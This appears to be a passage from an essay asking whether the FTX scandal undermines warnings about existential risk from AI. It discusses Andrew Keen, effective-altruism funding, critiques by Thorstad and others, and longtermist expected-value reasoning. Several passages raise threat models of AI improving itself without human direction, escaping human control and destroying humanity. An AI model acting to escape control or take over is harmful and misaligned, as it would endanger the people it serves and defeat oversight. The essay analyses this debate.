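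In an interview released five days before that discussion, Keen suggested to the critic Adam Kirsch that the aliens people hope to meet may already have arrived, because we have built them. Kirsch agreed that AI might be a nonhuman mind that could outlive us, but added that the loudest claims about AI come from people selling it. Keen was clearly willing to play with the idea, but he ended his September comments on the slowdown with "Pass the popcorn," so it is harder to tell how much it worries him.

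### Looking for FTX in his reasons

Keen's conversation with Nirit Weiss-Blatt would have been a natural place to mention FTX if it was a reason for his doubts. Weiss-Blatt studies how the media cover technology, and she argues that an organised "Panic Campaign" has spread the belief in an AI apocalypse. The undated episode description on Keen On America refers to Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's former chief scientist, so it is probably from after he left in May 2024. He is the only alleged campaigner named in it. Keen wrote that he was "not so sure" about Weiss-Blatt's theory, then admitted after talking to her that it "isn't entirely absurd".

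Her work came up again in the May 2026 discussion, this time a review of ten studies that found coverage of AI overwhelmingly negative. Keen attributed the negativity to genuine uncertainty, not a media panic. Both times, he had a good chance to say that somebody had manufactured the fear, with or without Bankman-Fried's money, but he was reluctant to.

Keen's attitude to Anthropic also fits badly with the idea that FTX soured him on AI warnings. FTX once owned part of the company, and Amodei is one of the most outspoken people giving those warnings. Yet in the notes on the papal episode, Keen is "Anthropic's newest fan", who has swapped his football team, Spurs, for Anthropic. The joke is about the company's valuation, and he may not care about its views on safety, but it would be an odd joke to make if he saw Anthropic as a relic of the scandal.

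Keen's earlier books explain some of his opinions better than the FTX collapse does. His dislike of Teare's leisured society recalls his 2006 attack on Web 2.0 as a utopian movement. According to an April 2026 description on Keen On America, even optimism in Silicon Valley "ends in more inequality", after Altman said that his favourite future would make everyone richer and worsen inequality. The remark could have come from *The Internet Is Not the Answer*, though the description doesn't attribute it to Keen.

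Keen's books explain much less about his doubts about extinction. They are full of warnings, and he is willing to make dire predictions himself, having once said that the newspaper business had twenty-five years left. In 2026 he defended his doubts with Wyman's view of history and the example of Ehrlich, neither of which has anything to do with FTX.

The scandal may have influenced Keen without his ever mentioning it, or he may have mentioned it in conversation and the descriptions left it out. His clearest remarks on extinction also come from well after the collapse, so there is no earlier opinion to compare them with.

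### When the backer is a fraud

Other people may still draw conclusions about AI from FTX, but it would be a bad argument, and the crudest one, to say that we should ignore the warnings because a fraudster paid for them. The Future Fund also supported Our World in Data, whose figures on child mortality did not become less accurate when FTX went bankrupt.

A better version of the argument is that most of us can't judge the technical claims about AI, so we rely on people who can, and it matters whether those people have good judgement. Several leaders of effective altruism knew Bankman-Fried personally and misjudged him. That is some reason to trust them less, although judging a friend's honesty and judging a technology are different skills.

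The FTX collapse is no reason to distrust everyone else who warns about existential risk from AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI may soon start improving itself without human direction. That same month, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (Qiushi, November 2026), which warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Neither government needed FTX's money. They may have picked up some of the ideas from researchers whom effective altruists paid, so their opinions are not wholly independent, but both governments want their countries to profit from AI and had good reason to look for flaws in the argument.

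### Whether donors inflated the alarm

A subtler argument is that the danger might be real but money has made it look bigger than it is. The fullest statement of this argument is an April 2024 article on the technology site Techdirt. The article is apparently by Weiss-Blatt, though the extract that Pam (2024) reposted as *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* has no byline. It describes how effective altruists won public favour with malaria nets and other help for the global poor. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, made AI safety a priority, and 80,000 Hours declared AI the world's most pressing problem. According to the article, the movement had "always been devoted to this agenda", although outsiders saw a change of direction.

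"Always" is too strong if it means that the poverty work was a front. The philosopher David Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert, in *David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, that the movement focused first on poverty and animals, then on longtermism from about 2020, and more recently on AI. Pierson and Gibert add that most of the movement's funding still went to global health and wellbeing in 2022. They also report that Open Philanthropy's grants for global catastrophic risks rose by 700% between 2019 and 2022.

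Thorstad thinks the focus on extinction did harm. He says philanthropic money and media attention, on a scale universities can't match, have pulled academic work on AI ethics towards the risk of human extinction. He also believes lobbying over extinction provoked a backlash against all AI regulation, which made it harder to act on fraud and deepfake pornography. Pierson wasn't convinced, because she saw plenty of jobs in AI ethics that had nothing to do with extinction.

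Very little of this argument depends on FTX, though so much money probably drew some extra attention. Open Philanthropy chose AI safety three years before FTX existed, and the Future Fund lasted only nine months. The alarm also grew after Bankman-Fried went bankrupt, when it should have subsided if he had been sustaining it.

The money also doesn't reliably buy agreement. Thorstad spent three years as a researcher at an Oxford institute connected to the movement, where his contract required him to spend half his time on longtermism, and he became one of its best critics. Pierson and Gibert used an effective altruist grant to start the podcast on which he criticised it. Keen's comments in September also point to far more money on the other side, since the investors holding up the American economy stood to lose a fortune if anyone took the warnings seriously enough to stop.

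### Bankman-Fried's arithmetic

The most interesting argument linking FTX to AI risk is that some longtermists reason as Bankman-Fried did, going by expected value even when the chance of success is tiny. If we distrust that method in a man running an exchange, perhaps we should also distrust it in people warning about AI.

The case for some projects to reduce extinction risk does depend on counting future people. Suppose a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100 million. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, it saves 80 lives in expectation, and a good malaria charity could save more for a modest sum. If we also count 10³⁰ future beings, a figure Thorstad mentions when describing how longtermists think, the same project saves 10²² lives in expectation, more than any malaria charity ever could. The project's advantage comes entirely from counting future beings, so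 anyone who rejects this kind of calculation should reject the project too.

Many warnings about AI don't depend on longtermism, because the people giving them think the danger is large. Toby Ord's estimate for AI alone was about one in ten over the next century. Nate Soares, whose book is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the risk much higher. In Bateman and Soares (2025), *Will AI Kill Us All?*, he argues that superintelligent AI could destroy all humans within our lifetimes, and that the United States, China and other countries should act together to stop it. If the risk were 10% and a treaty cut it to 9%, the treaty would save 80 million people in expectation, counting only people alive today. Thorstad himself notes that some people now argue we don't have to be longtermists to worry about such risks.

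A high risk doesn't make every project worthwhile, since one more research grant, like one more sandbag in a flood, may barely change the odds. But that is an objection to the grant and doesn't show that the risk is low.

Bankman-Fried's example arguably counts against those building AI more than against people such as Soares who want them all to stop. Bankman-Fried accepted, with caveats, Cowen's bet with the whole Earth as the stake. A company that thinks its product might kill everyone, and builds it anyway because the benefits could be vast, is making something like that bet.

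Soares may be wrong about the odds. Thorstad doesn't think existential risk is very high, and if he is right, the figure of 80 million lives should be proportionally lower. To settle that, we would have to find out what AI systems can do and whether people can control them, and FTX's finances aren't evidence about either.
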